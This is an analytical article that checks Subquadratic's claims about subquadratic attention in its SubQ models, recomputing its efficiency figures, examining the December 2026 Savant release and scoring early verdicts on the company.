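The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* noted that adapting an open model is common practice but fits poorly with a claim to have reinvented how language models work. Starting from an open model does not weaken Subquadratic's claim about attention, because the company replaced that part of the model. It does affect how the other scores should be interpreted. SubQ-1.1-Small got 85.4% on the science test GPQA Diamond, but much of that ability may have come from the original model.

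The most useful comparison would be between the original model and the converted one on the same tests. If Subquadratic named the original, anyone could download it and run the missing tests. Naming it would reveal almost nothing about the new attention method, so an expert should count the missing name against the company more than its silence about how SubQ chooses tokens.

In October, *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) publicly described a related method. It arranges summaries of the earlier tokens in a tree, and each new token searches from the top down instead of checking them all. Total computation grows faster than linearly but more slowly than quadratically, and converting an existing model takes only about a billion tokens of training. The method makes Subquadratic's claim more believable, because it shows that the computation for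 choosing tokens need not grow quadratically, but it also makes the company's achievement look less unusual.

### Checking the thousandfold claim

Ramirez and colleagues report that SubQ-1.1-Small needs 64.5 times less computing for attention than a dense version at 1 million tokens. If dense attention grows quadratically and SubQ's grows linearly, the saving grows in proportion to the length of the text. At 12 million tokens it should be

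64.5 × 12 = 774

They also report that at 12 million tokens the model uses only 0.13% of token pairs, which implies a saving of

1 / 0.0013 = 769

The two figures agree within rounding, since 0.13% could be rounded from anything between 0.125% and 0.135%, which is a 741- to 800-fold reduction. Neither figure is 1,000, though the report calls 0.13% "nearly a 1,000x reduction". At the reported rate, SubQ would reach a 1,000-fold reduction only at about 15.5 million tokens.

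The definitions don't quite match. The 64.5 counts computer operations, compared with the same model using dense attention, while the 0.13% counts pairs of tokens. The launch claim compared SubQ with other companies' models, which is a different baseline again. A saving in pairs equals a saving in operations only if choosing the pairs costs nothing. If choosing costs a fraction s of what the attention itself costs, then

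saving in operations = saving in pairs / (1 + s)

Even if the saving in pairs is 800 and the saving in operations is 774, s is only about 3%. So either SubQ uses very little computation to choose tokens, or the 64.5 figure leaves that computation out.

Another table in the report makes the omission look more likely. It compares Subquadratic's method with DeepSeek's when both keep the same number of tokens. At every length, it lists the same number of operations for Subquadratic's method as for DeepSeek's attention without the indexer, for example 568.3 trillion at 1 million tokens. The table therefore counts no operations for choosing tokens, although the whole claim depends on that step. Appen's timings are somewhat reassuring. They presumably included the choosing, and SubQ was still 56 times faster, so the choosing can't take very long at 1 million tokens.

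The agreement between 774 and 769 also shows only that the company's arithmetic is consistent. Both figures follow from the same setting, in which each token uses about 8,000 earlier ones, as in the table above. The match doesn't show that anyone measured the amount of computing at 12 million tokens.

The report also probably mislabels one figure. It gives 252 quadrillion operations for a single dense layer at 1 million tokens, about 28 times what Appen counted in May. But it also says that an NVIDIA H100 chip ran one dense layer in 54 seconds, and an H100 at its peak rate could do only about a fifth of 252 quadrillion operations in that time. The 252 quadrillion may be a total for many layers. The discrepancy hardly affects the ratio of 64.5, because SubQ's own figure is larger by a similar factor.

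Customers would notice a much smaller saving, because attention is only part of a model's computing. Suppose, for illustration, that attention made up 99% of a dense model's computing at 12 million tokens. Cutting that part 774-fold would reduce the total by a factor of about 89.

In the company's defence, Ramirez and colleagues describe their settings as very cautious and say that limited experiments with four times the sparsity went well. If those results held at 12 million tokens, the number of pairs would fall by a factor of more than 3,000. The thousandfold figure is about 30% higher than the saving the company had documented, but the method may be able to achieve it.

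### The December release

On 2 December 2026 Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, which anyone can use through an API. Savant can read 4 million tokens at once, a third of the 12 million the company announced in May. Alex Whedon, the co-founder who now runs the company, said customers needed time to get used to such a large window before the company expanded it (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*). That may be true, but a company might well give the same reason if it could not yet make 12 million tokens work reliably.

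Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that includes tracing chains of facts as well as finding single ones. RULER is much harder than finding one code, so this score is better evidence that the model can use a very long text. Savant's general abilities were close to those of the large laboratories' cheaper models. It scored 66.4% on DeepSWE, a programming test, where Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 71.0%. All these figures are the company's own.

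According to the announcement, Savant uses 575 times fewer operations per attention layer than dense attention at 4 million tokens. This figure shouldn't be put on the same curve as June's 64.5, which would extrapolate to only 258. The new figure is for a newer version of the method, and it includes the operations used to choose tokens and some fixed work on each token.

But the December figures can be checked against each other. Subquadratic says that Savant's computing per token is always the same, and that the saving grows from 23 times at 128,000 tokens to 575 times at 4 million. The longer text has 32 times as many tokens, so if computing per token were constant, the saving should have grown to about 700 times, even allowing for the fixed work. On the reported figures, each token takes roughly a fifth more computing in the longer text, so Savant's total computing grows slightly faster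 than linearly. There may be an innocent explanation for the discrepancy, such as a dense model with a different layout.

The waiting times show the same thing. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to begin its answer to a text of 1 million tokens and 45.00 seconds for 4 million, or 4.4 times as long. If dense attention had taken up most of the time, the wait would have grown nearly 16-fold. But a small quadratic part could be hiding in these figures. If the time is pn + qn², with n in millions of tokens, then

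p + q = 10.28 and 4p + 16q = 45.00

which gives p = 9.96 and q = 0.32. The quadratic part would take only 0.3 seconds at 1 million tokens and 5 seconds at 4 million, but 47 seconds at 12 million, more than a quarter of the total. So the missing 12-million-token window matters for more than marketing, because a quadratic cost would be easiest to see there.

Outsiders no longer need Appen to check much of this. Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, so a full 4-million-token test costs about 40 cents. An expert can hide several related facts in documents the company has never seen, ask questions that require combining them, and time the answers for texts of different lengths. The timings would need careful interpretation, since the company could quietly use more chips for longer texts.

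### Scoring the early verdicts

By 5 December, three days after Savant's release, later evidence had settled some of the early verdicts.

| Early verdict | Evidence since | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It is "AI Theranos" | Appen reviewed the code and measured large savings, and the public can use a model | Wrong |
| It is the biggest breakthrough since the transformer | Savant trails larger rivals on several tests, and Millidge published a related method | Untested, and less likely than in May |
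| It is subquadratic attention done well | Appen found nearly linear growth up to 1 million tokens, and Savant's waiting times fit | Right so far |
| Subquadratic adapted an open model | The company confirmed it in June | Right |
| The open model was Qwen | The company has not named it | Untested |
| The 52-fold speed-up is plausible (Cuth) | Appen measured 56-fold against the same dense program | Right |
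| The MRCR score of 83.0 is suspicious (Cuth) | Appen measured 86.2%, possibly on a newer version | Probably wrong |
| It may go the way of Magic.dev (Cuth) | Subquadratic released a public model within seven months | Wrong about the product, untested for 12 million tokens |
| Readers should reserve judgement (Cuth) | The next seven months settled several disputed points | Right |

McAteer offered only two possibilities, and on present evidence neither is correct. Rysana's less dramatic description has held up best. Subquadratic seems to have a useful method that it oversold. This is common among start-ups, and an expert in May should have considered it more likely than either extreme.

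In June, Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave The Next Web a more careful verdict. "They may have built something real and useful," he said, but the public evidence did not yet show that they had solved the problem of quadratic attention. The December release supports Depue's view that the system may be useful, but it does not settle his doubt about quadratic attention. The company has not published how SubQ chooses tokens or how much computation that takes, and customers cannot yet use the context lengths at which any remaining quadratic growth in computation would be obvious. Subquadratic was also aiming for a context of 50 million tokens in the last quarter of 2026, according to Cuth, but with less than four weeks left it was selling a context of 4 million.
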